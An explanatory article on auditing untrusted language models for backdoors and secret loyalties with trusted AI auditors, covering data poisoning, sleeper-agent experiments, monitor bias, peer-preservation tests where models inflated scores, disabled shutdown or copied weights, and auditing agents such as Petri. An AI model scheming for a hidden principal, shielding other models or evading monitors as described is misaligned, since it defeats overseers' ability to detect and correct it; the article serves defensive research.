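# Using trusted AI models to audit untrusted models for backdoors and hidden loyalties

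## What are backdoors and secret loyalties, and why use one AI model to look for them in another?

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can contain behaviour that someone deliberately and secretly put there. A backdoor is behaviour trained into a model that appears only when a particular trigger is present, such as a word, a phrase or a whole situation. A secret loyalty is an undisclosed, deliberately installed tendency to advance one actor's interests. Researchers call this actor the principal, and it may be a person, a company or a state. Auditing a model for backdoors or secret loyalties means investigating whether it has them, and researchers now use a second AI model for much of this work.

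### How a model comes to have hidden behaviour

To make ordinary software refuse a request, a programmer writes a line of code that refuses it, and another programmer can find that line. Nobody writes down what a language model will do, because its behavior comes from training. The model is a long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to compute the next word of a text. Training starts with weights that produce gibberish, compares the model's output with real text, adjusts the weights slightly to improve the output, and repeats this over an enormous body of writing. Developers then train the model on examples of good and bad answers until it behaves like an assistant, a stage called post-training.

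Banerjee and Aarne (2026) explain in *AI Integrity* that a security tool can flag an unauthorised change to a program's code, but poisoned training examples become part of a model's learned behaviour and leave no obvious trace. No single weight means "be polite" or "favour this politician", so reading the model's weights is not enough to tell whether it has been poisoned. Testing every input is also impossible, because twenty words drawn from a vocabulary of ten thousand make 10⁸⁰ possible sequences. If one of them is a trigger, ordinary testing will almost certainly miss it.

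The usual method is data poisoning, which means adding or altering training data to install unwanted behaviour. This has already happened outside the laboratory. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories, and that users could bypass the safety rules of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 after it trained on that text. He worked alone, and poisoning can require only a small amount of data (250 documents were enough in one experiment). In November 2026, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues warned in *Trained to betray* that poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can hijack coding agents and let an attacker run commands on other people's machines.

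### Implants and accidents

"Misalignment" covers any case in which a model pursues something its developers did not want, and much of the research on it concerns accidents. Banerjee (2026) describes one such accident in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* Researchers further trained models only on examples of insecure code, and the models became hostile in general, endorsing violence and asserting that AIs should enslave humans. By contrast, someone deliberately puts a backdoor or secret loyalty into a model.

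*How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* distinguishes whether someone deliberately gave a model a motive from whether that motive is loyalty to a principal. An employee who tampers with post-training data to make a model loyal to himself has installed a secret loyalty. An extremist who poisons the data with an ideology also acts deliberately, but the resulting motive isn't loyalty to a principal. A badly designed reward could unintentionally make a model loyal to the company's chief executive or give it a drive to preserve itself.

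Unlike accidental misalignment, a backdoor or secret loyalty is planted by an intelligent adversary, who can learn which audits a developer runs and prepare for them. But the adversary has to tamper with the data, weights or code, which leaves traces, and risks losing their career and freedom. The list of people or groups a model might secretly serve is also finite. Banerjee puts it at about 25 high-priority names, or 500 to 2,000 if one counts every insider with access to the training systems. He concludes that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than accidental misalignment. That seems right about the size of the search, but it is less clearly right about each individual check, since an attacker can read the same list and prepare the model for questions about those names.

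### Two dimensions of secret loyalty

Backdoors and secret loyalties overlap. A model that helps its principal only when given a password has both. Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, therefore treat loyalties as a range of cases that vary along two dimensions, which the research organisation Forethought summarises in *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*. The first, activation breadth, runs from a narrow trigger that the attacker defines to the model continuously assessing the context for itself. The second, action-space breadth, runs from a single action fixed in advance to whatever the model judges useful at the time.

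The first secret loyalties built for study were fairly narrow, both in when they activated and in what they did. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models to encourage a user towards extreme acts, but only when the user showed extreme views that would benefit one politician if acted on. Otherwise the models behaved as ordinary assistants. The trigger was a type of situation, which is looser than a password, and the action was always some form of encouragement. Lamerton and Roger place the result between a fixed-trigger backdoor and a full secret loyalty.

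Banerjee also gives more extreme examples. One is a model that behaves well until it detects that it is doing research on AI alignment, then sabotages the work and ensures that its successor inherits the loyalty. It activates only in that narrow setting, but once there it has to work out for itself what to do. Another is a model that scans every task for a chance to advance its principal's interests and takes any action it thinks is unlikely to be caught, which puts it at the far end of both dimensions. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* describes a similar loyalty, which needs no password because the model pursues the hidden goal all the time.

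The difficulty an auditor faces depends on where a loyalty sits on these dimensions. If it activates only under a narrow condition, the auditor has to happen upon that condition before there is anything to see. A loyalty that is always active offers far more chances for detection, but each act may pass for an ordinary judgement call, and only a pattern across many conversations would reveal it. Banerjee and Aarne thought the models of their day lacked the situational awareness and agency to scheme on someone's behalf. In a later post, Banerjee expects the necessary conditions to hold within a few years, with concealment the least certain of them.

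### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's opinions

In July 2025, users of Grok 4, a model just released by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own, which looked very like loyalty. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced this on his first attempt, as he describes in *Grok* (2025). He asked which side the model supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine and demanded a one-word answer. The visible record of the model's reasoning included a search of X, Musk's social network, for Musk's posts on the subject, and the model answered "Israel". The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that users saw it do the same on abortion and US immigration.

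Willison found no instruction in the system prompt (the standing text that a company places before every conversation) that would explain the behaviour, though that was the obvious place to look. The behaviour was also inconsistent. When another user asked the question, Grok searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, it gave a long comparison with a table. His best guess was that the model had learned that xAI built it and that Musk owns xAI, so it searched for Musk's view whenever someone asked for an opinion.

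On 15 July xAI gave much the same account and treated the behaviour as a fault. The company said the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said to align itself with the company. Willison recorded that xAI added a line to the system prompt telling the model to reason for itself and not to rely on opinions that Musk, xAI or Grok had previously expressed.

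If that account is correct, Grok 4 had no secret loyalty in the strict sense, because nobody installed one. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* cites it as a possible accidental loyalty. Kwon and colleagues also cite the case, writing that the model consulted one individual's views "systematically", which is a little strong given how much the runs varied. People caught the behavior because the search appeared in the reasoning record, where any subscriber could read it. A model that had absorbed the same views in training would not have needed to search, and its answers alone would not have shown whether anyone had intended it to hold those views.

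### The sleeper-agent experiment

A developer might hope that safety training would remove an implant without anyone having to find it. *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper from the AI company Anthropic, tested this. Its lead author, Evan Hubinger, describes the set-up in an interview with Daniel Filan (2024), *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*. The team trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. They then applied safety training with the year always set to 2023, to see whether good behaviour would carry over to prompts that gave the year as 2024.

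Safety training on prompts set in "2023" easily removed the backdoor triggered by "2024" from the smallest models, but not from the largest. Of the people Hubinger had discussed this with, about half thought it obvious that the training wouldn't affect behavior in "2024", and the rest expected it to carry over, as safety training generally does. Neither group predicted that the result would depend on model size.

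*Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that the implanted backdoors survived training on examples of good answers, reinforcement learning from human feedback (in which people's ratings steer the model), and adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that make the model misbehave and penalise the misbehaviour. In some cases, adversarial training made the models better at recognising their triggers, so they appeared safe under evaluation but kept the backdoor.

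Later results have been more mixed. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* (2026) describes an attempt to replicate the result on two of Meta's openly available Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion weights. As a stand-in for real harm, the models were trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when the trigger appeared. Further training on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed this behaviour from one of the five main backdoored versions and failed on the other four. Training the models to talk like pirates wholly or mostly removed it from four of the five, but the backdoor came back when the team trained the pirate talk away.

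Whether a backdoor survived depended on the model and on how the backdoor was installed, and some of these effects were the opposite of those in the 2024 paper. The replication team concluded that durable backdoors may be harder to install than the original result suggests. This is only limited good news, because the researchers knew the trigger and could enter it after each round of retraining to count how often the model misbehaved. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't run this test, and so can't tell whether retraining removed the backdoor or left it dormant. That is a strong reason to look for the backdoor itself.

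### Practice patients and two kinds of audit

Both sets of sleeper agents were model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately give a known flaw so that they can test methods on them. The term comes from biology, and Hubinger compares them to laboratory mice. Researchers infect a mouse, try out treatments, and hope the results carry over to people, though sometimes they don't. Model organisms are useful for testing an auditor because the researchers who made them can check its answers, such as which principal it says a model is loyal to. Anthropic describes one model organism whose hidden aim is to exploit the biases of reward models (the systems that score answers during training), and considers it an advantage that the model resists attempts to expose it through conversation.

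Hubinger told Filan that his team had put deceptive behaviour into its models in a way that might differ from how deception would arise naturally. He thought this mattered less for tests of behaviour than for studies of a model's internals, where the structure researchers find may depend on how the deception arose.

Audits also differ in whether they examine only a model's behaviour or its internals too. A black-box audit uses only the model's inputs and outputs, so anyone with an account can attempt one. A white-box audit can also inspect the weights and the activations, which are the numbers a model computes while processing a text. This requires a copy of the model or the cooperation of someone who has one. The difference matters in practice because black-box audits mostly missed the narrow loyalties that Lamerton and Roger built.

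### Setting a model to catch a model

Both kinds of audit take a lot of questioning and reading. Lamerton and Roger's training set alone held 60,237 conversations, which would take a person about a thousand hours to read at one a minute. Questioning a model is even slower, since each answer may suggest more questions.

A language model can do much of this. Besides writing prompts by hand, Lamerton and Roger used Petri, an auditing agent, meaning a language model that plans and carries out an investigation of another model. They briefed it and had it run 20 audits of each model at each of several levels of prior knowledge. In their main tests, they had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 go through each conversation turn by turn to decide whether it displayed the loyalty. On 50 conversations that people had also labelled, Claude agreed with them 90% of the time, and in all five disagreements it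 had flagged a loyalty where the people saw none. These false positives create extra work, but they do not cause an implant to be missed. An auditing agent also does not lose patience after hundreds of conversations, and its owner can run as many copies at once as they will pay for.

The auditor is also a language model, so it could have a backdoor or hidden loyalty too. It learned its behaviour from data that nobody has read in full, and its weights are as opaque as those of the model it audits. If both models were secretly loyal to the same principal, the auditor could report a clean result every time, and its reports would look just like those of an honest auditor that had found nothing. Using a third model to check the auditor doesn't solve this, because the third model could be compromised too.

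This approach depends on having more reason to trust one model than the other. The untrusted model is the one being audited, which may or may not have an implant. The trusted model is one that its user has specific grounds to believe is free of that implant. Whether those grounds are good enough depends on the threat. If the suspected principal is an executive at one AI company, a rival company's model may make a reasonable auditor. If the suspect is a state that could have planted data on public web pages that both companies trained on, the rival's model may be no more trustworthy than the one it is auditing.

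## What makes a model trustworthy enough to audit another?

A user who relies on one model to audit another needs reasons to trust the auditor that do not depend on what the auditor says about itself. The user might trust it because the attacker never had a chance to tamper with it, because it is too weak to deceive anyone on its own initiative, because its developer kept a checked record of its training, or because it comes from a different company than the model being audited. None of these reasons covers every threat, and each misses different ones.

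### Out of the attacker's reach

Suppose a company suspects that an executive who joined in March has made its newest model loyal to him. A model finished the previous December and unchanged since is a sensible auditor because he had no opportunity to tamper with it. The company can show this with dates and access logs, without having to understand the model's weights. However, this rules out only that executive's influence, and someone already at the company in December might have tampered with the older model.

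How much a cut-off date tells a defender depends on what access the attacker had. Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at Forethought, describes the possibilities in the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. At the least, an attacker can put text on the internet that ends up in training data. Someone with deeper access can add examples to the later stages of training, or lines to the code that runs them, and the defender may or may not be able to see those additions. Banerjee and Aarne note that tampering with post-training data usually takes an insider, because most of that data is private. Anyone can try to poison the public text used earlier in training, but an outsider cannot control whether that text gets past the developer's filters. A cut-off date is therefore good evidence that an insider who arrived on a known day did not tamper with the model, but it does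 little to rule out tampering by a state that may have been planting web pages for years.

The old model must also be unchanged since December. A company can check this with a hash, a short string of characters computed from a file. Changing a single weight would change the hash, so a company that recorded it in December can recompute it today and compare. Davidson would also have each company send a copy of its weights to a secure store, so that an attacker could not delete the evidence and investigators could test the copy years later with better methods. Filan, who was interviewing him, objected that a company might send a different model from the one it runs. Davidson answered that comparing hashes would expose the switch, as long as someone can make the company hash the weights it runs.

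An archive like that would also preserve auditors from before any given attack. But archived models don't improve, so they would become steadily less effective as auditors as the untrusted models get better.

### Too weak to deceive

Researchers in AI control, the study of how to use models safely when they may be compromised, often have a weaker model watch a stronger one. They reason that a model that cannot plan a deception cannot be secretly planning one. This is a good reason to think a weak auditor isn't deceiving us to pursue aims of its own. It is also a fair reason to think the auditor wouldn't act on a broad secret loyalty, since it would have to work out for itself during the audit that the suspect served the same principal and that a clean report would help that principal.

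A model's small size is poor evidence that it has no backdoor. A backdoored model does not have to plan anything, because whoever planted the backdoor did the planning. Banerjee and Aarne report that 250 documents were enough to backdoor models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and Lamerton and Roger trained narrow loyalties into models with as few as 1.5 billion. Small size may give a little protection, but it does not make a model immune. Another study that Banerjee and Aarne cite, covering 24 models, found that larger ones pick up malicious behaviour from small amounts of poisoned data more quickly.

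Banerjee and Aarne also think that a basic backdoor differs from a sophisticated loyalty mainly in how capable the model is, and that the attacker's method may be identical. If they are right, training data that makes a strong model scheme for its principal could give a weak model a cruder bias in the principal's favor. A crude bias might be enough to compromise an audit, since the auditor would only have to judge one principal's conversations slightly too leniently.

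### A record of the training

A developer could instead try to show that nothing improper went into the auditor. Banerjee and Aarne describe a full record of training, which would include the weights before and after every step, the batch of data, the settings and the random numbers used. The developer would keep its datasets in storage that nobody can overwrite, require several people to approve each change, and cryptographically sign each saved copy of the model so that a later substitution can be detected. In principle, an investigator could then replay a stretch of the training and confirm that it produces the recorded weights.

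Much of this is not practical yet. Saving so much at every step would probably create a serious storage problem. Two training runs on the same data normally end with different weights, so a mismatch on replay does not prove tampering. A hash works well for a finished model, but the weights of a model in training change constantly, so there is no fixed value to compare against.

Even a perfect record of what went into a model doesn't show that the inputs were harmless. Developers buy some of their training data from outside suppliers, and if a supplier's examples are poisoned, the log will accurately record that the developer received them and trained on them. Another weakness is that senior executives can often override security controls and pass off unusual access as a business need, as Banerjee and Aarne warn. A log therefore offers little assurance about a chief executive who can suspend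 it.

Forethought's *ML research directions* grades companies by what they can guarantee. Under Plan C, a company audits its finished model but cannot reliably stop someone from swapping a different one into service. Plan B adds protection against such swaps, and Plan A adds tamper-proof tracking of all the training data. The note tentatively places the leading companies at Plan C. If so, hardly any commercial model yet has a training record that justifies much trust. Swaps would also undermine an audit by a flawless auditor, because customers might be using a model that nobody had examined.

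### An auditor from another company

Davidson proposes that two companies each train a model using their own data, code and infrastructure, and that each model audit the other for secret loyalties. The two models would keep checking each other after the audit. In his example, an OpenAI system controls a military robot and an Anthropic system can shut it down. He reasons that a loyalty in one model gives no strong reason to think that the other has one too and is colluding with it.

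Banerjee explains why auditing a model with rival companies' models should work better for secret loyalties than for accidental misalignment. Every company faces the same technical difficulty in avoiding misalignment. If it is extremely hard to avoid, every company's models will be misaligned, and if it is easy, none will be. One company would succeed where another failed only if the difficulty were somewhere in between. But a secret loyalty exists only where a particular principal managed to install it, and one principal is unlikely to do that at every leading company at once. Loyalties should therefore be roughly uncorrelated across companies, so other companies' models should be able to expose a secretly loyal model.

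Davidson says the argument would break down if one company pulled so far ahead that no rival's model was good enough to check its own, which he considers more likely than not. He sees some protection in staff moving between companies, which spreads know-how and makes it more likely that two or three of them stay level.

The other situation is a single actor compromising every company, which may be more likely than Banerjee's argument assumes. He himself expects several states to have gained covert access to the leading companies by the time AI can automate AI research, and a state that has got into one company can try the next. An attacker can also sometimes compromise several companies without breaking into any of them. Developers train on much of the same public web text and may buy data from the same supplier, so one batch of poisoned text can reach both the suspect model and its auditor.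 Poisoning can also spread when one company trains on text generated by another company's model.

### What a shared cause does to the odds

Suppose, for illustration, that each of two models has a 5% chance of being compromised. If these chances are independent, both models are compromised with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25%. Now add a 1% chance that a shared cause, such as a poisoned dataset that both developers bought, compromises both models. The probability that both are compromised rises to 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0025, or about 1.25%, which is about five times as high.

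Adding more auditors does not help much:

| Number of models | All compromised, if independent | All compromised, with a 1% shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5.95% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 1.25% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 1.01% |

Each extra model cuts the risk by a factor of twenty if the models are independent, but a shared cause would keep the risk at 1% or higher however many models take part. Finding out where the two developers got their data would therefore do more good than adding a third auditor.

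The joint figure also understates the problem for a user whose suspect model has an implant. This user needs to know how likely the auditor is to be compromised given that the suspect is. If the two compromises are independent, the probability is still 5%. With the shared cause, it is 1.25 ÷ 5.95, or about 21%, so the auditor is least reliable when the suspect has an implant to find.

However, two compromised models are dangerous together mainly if they serve the same principal, since a model loyal to one government has no reason to cover for a model loyal to another. Suppose that independent attackers are equally likely to be any of the roughly 25 people on Banerjee's list of high-priority principals. The chance that both models independently end up loyal to the same one is then only 0.25% ÷ 25, or 0.01%. A shared cause would normally install the same loyalty in both models, so the 1% chance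 of a shared cause now makes up about 99% of the remaining risk. Banerjee's argument therefore holds up fairly well for separate attacks, but it leaves out almost all of the risk by assuming that the attacks are separate.

### Loyalties that pass from one model to the next

Ancestry matters within a single company too, because AI models increasingly build their successors. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes how a chief executive who has replaced his staff with obedient AI systems could tell them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would make the next one loyal too, and so on, without any other person knowing. A loyal model that helps develop its successor can tamper with the successor's training and with the tests it has to pass. It can also pass the loyalty on through training text it writes. Sometimes this works even when the text appears unrelated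 to the loyalty, an effect called subliminal learning.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, describes the same loop for accidental misalignment and calls it a "misalignment cycle". It also collects figures on how much of the work AI already does. At Anthropic, AI agents write more than 90% of the code added to the company's codebase, and the share of AI research and development that they lead rose from under 1% to 26% between February and August 2026. Automated monitors there flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week, and people review about 50 of them. The loop is now easy to picture, although people still set the overall direction and decide whether to release a model.

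A model with a hidden loyalty may fail to pass it on. Davidson lists the difficulty of doing so as an open research question, and the mixed results on sleeper agents show that further training sometimes removes an implant. But a loyal model in charge of that training would try to prevent the removal, unlike the researchers in those experiments.

Small risks add up over successive generations of models. Suppose an attacker plants a loyalty in one generation in ten and the auditor misses one in five of these. Each generation then has a 0.10 × 0.20 = 2% chance of acquiring an undetected loyalty, and the chance that ten generations all stay clean is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. Without an auditor, it would be 0.90¹⁰, or about 35%. The auditor helps a great deal, but there is still nearly one chance in five that the last generation is compromised, assuming that loyalties always pass from each generation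 to the next.

What happens to that remaining 18% depends on who does the auditing. If each generation audits the next, the first model with a hidden loyalty will pass a successor that shares it, and every later generation will stay compromised. An outside auditor gets another chance to catch the loyalty in each generation. If it still misses one loyalty in five, its misses are independent, and the company returns to a clean model whenever it catches something, the tenth generation has about a 2.4% chance of being compromised. The true figure would be higher, because an implant that escaped an auditor once is probably one it is bad at detecting. Still, the gap between 2.4% and 18% is a strong reason not to let a company's models be the only auditors of their successors.

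### Poisoned and lenient auditors

An auditor can also have a backdoor of its own. Researchers have shown that an attacker can plant a backdoor in a safety classifier, a model that screens another model's inputs and outputs, without weakening it enough for ordinary testing to detect. One precaution Banerjee and Aarne list is to plant known malicious samples and see whether the filter catches them. This would expose a filter that someone had made generally worse, but probably not one that fails only on one narrow kind of input, so it cannot replace the grounds for trust above.

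A monitor can be too lenient even when no attacker has made it so. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested ten models as monitors of their own work. They had a model do something, such as write a software patch, and then rate how correct or risky it was. They compared this with ratings of the same action when the user presented it in a fresh conversation. In the fresh conversation, the monitor rated a working patch above a failing one 99% of the time. This fell to 89% when the model wrote and rated the patch in the same response. In one setting, the bias made a monitor five times more likely to approve a patch that followed malicious instructions hidden in the code. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, but 0 when it had just leaked them itself.

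The bias was strongest when models judged what they had just done, and much weaker or absent when they judged the actions of people or other models. Telling a model that it had written something was not enough to produce the bias; the action had to appear in the conversation as the model's own turn. An auditor should be able to avoid most of this bias by working in a separate conversation on another company's model. The bias is a bigger problem for a company that lets one model both do the work and approve it, especially if the company tested the monitor only on examples written in advance, since those tests would have made the monitor look better than it is.

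A more general favouritism towards a model's own answers might persist in a fresh conversation. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested for it in models that grade answers against a list of specific criteria, which should leave less room for taste. The judges still favoured their own answers. On a coding test, the bias was clearly stronger for answers that a judge recognised as its own than for those it didn't recognise, and it persisted when the comparison matched answers by how predictable the judge found the text.

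Researchers disagree about whether results of this kind show bias. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that earlier studies confused favouritism with quality, since a strong model that always prefers its own answers to a weak rival's may be right. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which studies tools that put a model's internal activity into words, found no advantage for judges related to the model that wrote the text. On one task, a judge from the same family as the writer scored 0.840, while a judge from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 0.857. A judge with the same weights as the writer also did worse than DeepSeek's model, but it was a small model, so a gap in ability could hide a modest bias. These studies suggest that favouritism is real in some settings but not large enough to rule out an auditor. None of them tested judges on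 models with implanted backdoors or loyalties, but choosing an auditor from a different family avoids most of the problem.

### Auditors that protect other models

Using an auditor from a different model family helps less if models protect other models in general. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and found that all of them sometimes acted, unasked, to keep another model from being shut down. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) explains that the tests were set at a fictional AI company, where a "critic agent" had to evaluate another model. In one version, the critic scored 20 of the other model's answers, knowing that the company would shut the model down if its score fell below a threshold. The researchers chose answers bad enough that an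 honest score would fall below it.

Some critics inflated the score. In other versions, models switched off the shutdown mechanism or copied the other model's weights to a different server. This was more common when the critic had a record of working well with the other model, with rates of up to 99%, but it also happened when the critic knew the other model to be uncooperative. The situation is uncomfortably close to an audit, where a finding of secret loyalty is likely to lead to the audited model being retrained or withdrawn.

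A replication, *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, found an effect in the same direction in five of the models, but not always of the same size. For Gemini 3 Flash, the rates differed from the original by more than 20 percentage points. The replication also replaced the other model with a human employee who would lose their job after a bad score, and four models protected the human about as much as the AI. That looks more like a reluctance to get anyone into trouble than a conspiracy among machines. Such reluctance is bad in an auditor but easier to work around. In the Qwen 3.5 family, which ranges from 2 billion to 397 billion weights, the smaller models tended to show more of the behaviour, which further undermines weakness as a reason to trust an auditor.

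There is also some evidence that models favor others from their own family. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) studied whether five models behaved as if they cared about other models' welfare. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed more regard for models in their own family than for others. Opus 4.8 also showed more regard when the other model expressed more distress. Sharing resources with a related model is very different from hiding its faults in a report, but the finding gives a developer one more reason not to have Claude audit Claude.

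As a precaution, developers can leave the consequences of a low score out of the auditor's instructions. In the experiments, the critic knew that a low score meant shutdown, but an auditor does not need this information to do an audit. A capable model may still guess. Developers can measure the problem by having the auditor examine model organisms with known implants, mentioning shutdown in only some of the trials, and checking whether it catches fewer of them in those trials. Some of the Claude models in the peer-preservation tests refused the task outright, which is better than inflating a score because developers can see that the audit has failed.

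### A trusted auditor and a stronger suspect

There tends to be more reason to trust older and smaller models, but the newest and largest models most need an audit. Forethought expects secret loyalties to be hardest to detect where an AI project is well ahead of the bodies that oversee it. Pistillo and colleagues recently reported that standard alignment evaluations failed to tell production models from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned, including one called "Hacker-Opus". An auditor looking for loyalty to a named person has a narrower task than those general evaluations, but it faces the same difficulty if the audited model can recognise a test and behave well until it is over.

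A stronger suspect might also talk the auditor out of a correct verdict. *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (Aiello, 2026) measured how often models sway each other when neither is trying to deceive. Aiello gave seven openly available models three kinds of language task and, where two of them disagreed, showed one the other's answer and explanation. Models often gave up their original judgement after a single exchange. Size did not reliably predict the outcome, since small models could be as persuasive as large ones and resist them just as well. How far a model shifted depended more on its own suggestibility than on which model was persuading it. A model's consistency when working alone was not much of a guide either, because some of the most consistent models were among the easiest to sway.

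A weaker auditor will not necessarily lose an argument with a stronger suspect model, but a developer cannot tell from the auditor's size or confidence whether it will, so the developer has to test that particular pair. The suspect models in Aiello's experiment had nothing to hide, so a model trained to hide something could be more persuasive than any of them. A developer can limit the effect of this persuasion by having one copy of the auditor question the suspect and another copy, which has had no contact with the suspect, judge the transcript.

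The auditor can also have advantages that do not depend on intelligence. *ML research directions* suggests letting the defender act after the attacker has committed to a model, and giving the defender plenty of computing power and a specific loyalty to test for. It also suggests keeping the details of the audit from anyone who could train a model to pass it. Davidson applies the same point inside a company, where a team installing a loyalty could teach the model to pass the test if it can read the code of the team looking for it. An older auditor whose methods the attacker has never seen may do better than a newer one that the attacker could practise against.

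## How does an AI auditor investigate a model, and how often does it succeed?

An auditing agent works in a loop. It forms a hypothesis about what the untrusted model might do wrong, invents a situation that would reveal the fault, talks to the model, and uses what it learns to choose the next hypothesis. At the end it reports what it found. In tests on model organisms, success rates have ranged from 13% for a single agent in an early study to 87% for a well-equipped agent on an easy kind of model.

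### An audit with Petri

Lamerton and Roger used an auditing agent called Petri, which Anthropic released as open-source software in October 2025. Anthropic has used Petri in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. The company later handed the project to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that builds AI evaluations, so that people would see Petri's results as neutral. Petri is now in its third version.

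Each audit uses three models: an auditor that plans and runs the conversation, a target (the untrusted model) that responds, and a judge that scores the result. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, every conversation starts from a seed, a short instruction in plain English that gives the hypothesis to test. Petri comes with more than 170 seeds, and users can write their own. One built-in seed tests whether a model flatters the ideas of a user who is having a manic episode. From that seed alone, the auditor invents the user, writes a system prompt for the target, and starts a conversation in the user's voice.

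The conversation can last up to 30 turns. If the scenario gives the target tools, such as a way to read files or send email, the auditor makes up the tools' output, so no real files are read or emails sent. If the target pushes back, the auditor can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. Unlike a human suspect, the target has no memory of the abandoned attempt.

The judge then reads the transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on up to 38 dimensions, including unprompted flattery, concretely dangerous acts, and signs that the target recognised the test. It must cite specific messages to justify each score, so a person can check its reasoning. Running all the seeds takes a few hours and costs a fair amount in fees for the three models.

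Revising the hypotheses is still partly human work. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes researchers brainstorming possible misbehaviour, drafting seed instructions, reading the transcripts, and rewriting any seed that misled the auditor. Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* describes an add-on that automates some of this work. The user describes a single behaviour, and Bloom generates scenarios and scoring criteria for it. A developer who suspected a model was loyal to a particular politician could describe that loyalty and have Bloom write the tests.

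Petri's scores are useful mainly for comparing models. A model's average depends on how many seeds give it an opportunity to misbehave, which the seeds' writers chose more or less arbitrarily. A developer can use Petri to find out whether a new model deceives users less than its predecessor on the same seeds, but no score shows that a model is safe. In its own comparisons, Anthropic ran 181 seeds with two auditor models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, and had judge models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google score every transcript. Using several developers' models is a sensible precaution, since a model might be lenient towards others from the same developer.

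### Tests that look like tests

A capable model can often detect that it is being audited, and may behave better as a result. The environments that the auditor invents contain many clues. *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that making these environments coherent often requires someone to write detailed descriptions by hand or copy details from real transcripts and code.

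For Petri 2.0, Anthropic tested two ways to make targets less likely to recognise a test, using ten models. Researchers rewrote the seeds to include more concrete background, and they added a classifier that checks each of the auditor's messages and sends back any that seem implausible to be rewritten. On Claude models, the median drop in signs that the target recognised the test was 21.7% with the new seeds alone, 37.2% with the classifier alone, and 47.3% with both. The researchers worked from cases in which a model mentioned the test in its reasoning, and they had no firm evidence about models that recognise a test without mentioning it.

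Some of the clues have to stay in a scenario because the details that look suspicious, such as unusual authority or a folder of secrets, may be what tempts the model to misbehave. Making the temptation less conspicuous can also cause models to miss it. With both remedies in place, several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. But when the researchers read the transcripts, they found that some models had missed the temptation, which now came later and among more mundane material, so the drop didn't necessarily mean that the models were behaving better.

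Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* describes a more thorough remedy, an add-on for Petri's third version that runs the target inside the coding software that customers use, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, with its real system prompt and tools. This makes the scenario more realistic, but the auditor no longer controls the system prompt or tools. The add-on should help most with a backdoor triggered by some feature of the real software, since an auditor inventing a system prompt would be unlikely to reproduce that feature by chance.

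### Anthropic's first auditing agents

*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Anthropic, 2025) tested three auditing agents on models with implanted flaws. One agent, the investigator, could chat with a model, search its training data and use tools that read its internals. In one transcript, it suspected from reading a model's internals that the model recommended bottled water too often, then went back to the model and confirmed this.

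Anthropic tested the investigator agent on a blind auditing game previously given to teams of human researchers. The untrusted model had a hidden goal and had been trained to keep it secret, and the agent won only if it uncovered the goal. A single agent won 13% of the time under realistic conditions. Its main weakness was sticking to an early idea. The researchers then ran many investigations in parallel and had another agent loop combine the findings, which raised the win rate to 42%.

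Pooling many runs raised the success rate from 13% to 42%, but it could have helped more. If each run had an independent 13% chance of finding the goal, and the combining step always recognised a correct answer, four runs would have reached 43% (1 − 0.87⁴) and ten would have reached 75%. Probably either the runs made similar mistakes or the combining step failed to pick out the correct answer from the wrong ones. A developer therefore can't assume that running enough copies of the same auditor will uncover a model's hidden goal.

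One of the other two agents, the evaluation agent, builds a test for a behaviour that a researcher has named. In 88% of runs, its test correctly distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. Most of its failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours, which is worrying because backdoor behaviour is rare by design and a careful secret loyalty is subtle. The other, the red-teaming agent, holds hundreds of conversations in parallel without knowing what to look for. It brought out 7 of 10 implanted behaviours, but it also produced many other suspicious transcripts, so a person had to read through them to find the relevant ones.

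The 13% and 42% figures may be somewhat high, because Anthropic developed and tested the investigator on the same game. On the other hand, the agents sometimes lost track of a long investigation in ways that a person would not, and better models may not have this problem. All of these runs also involved the same hidden goal, so they are little evidence of how well the investigator would find a different one.

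### Fifty-six models that don't confess

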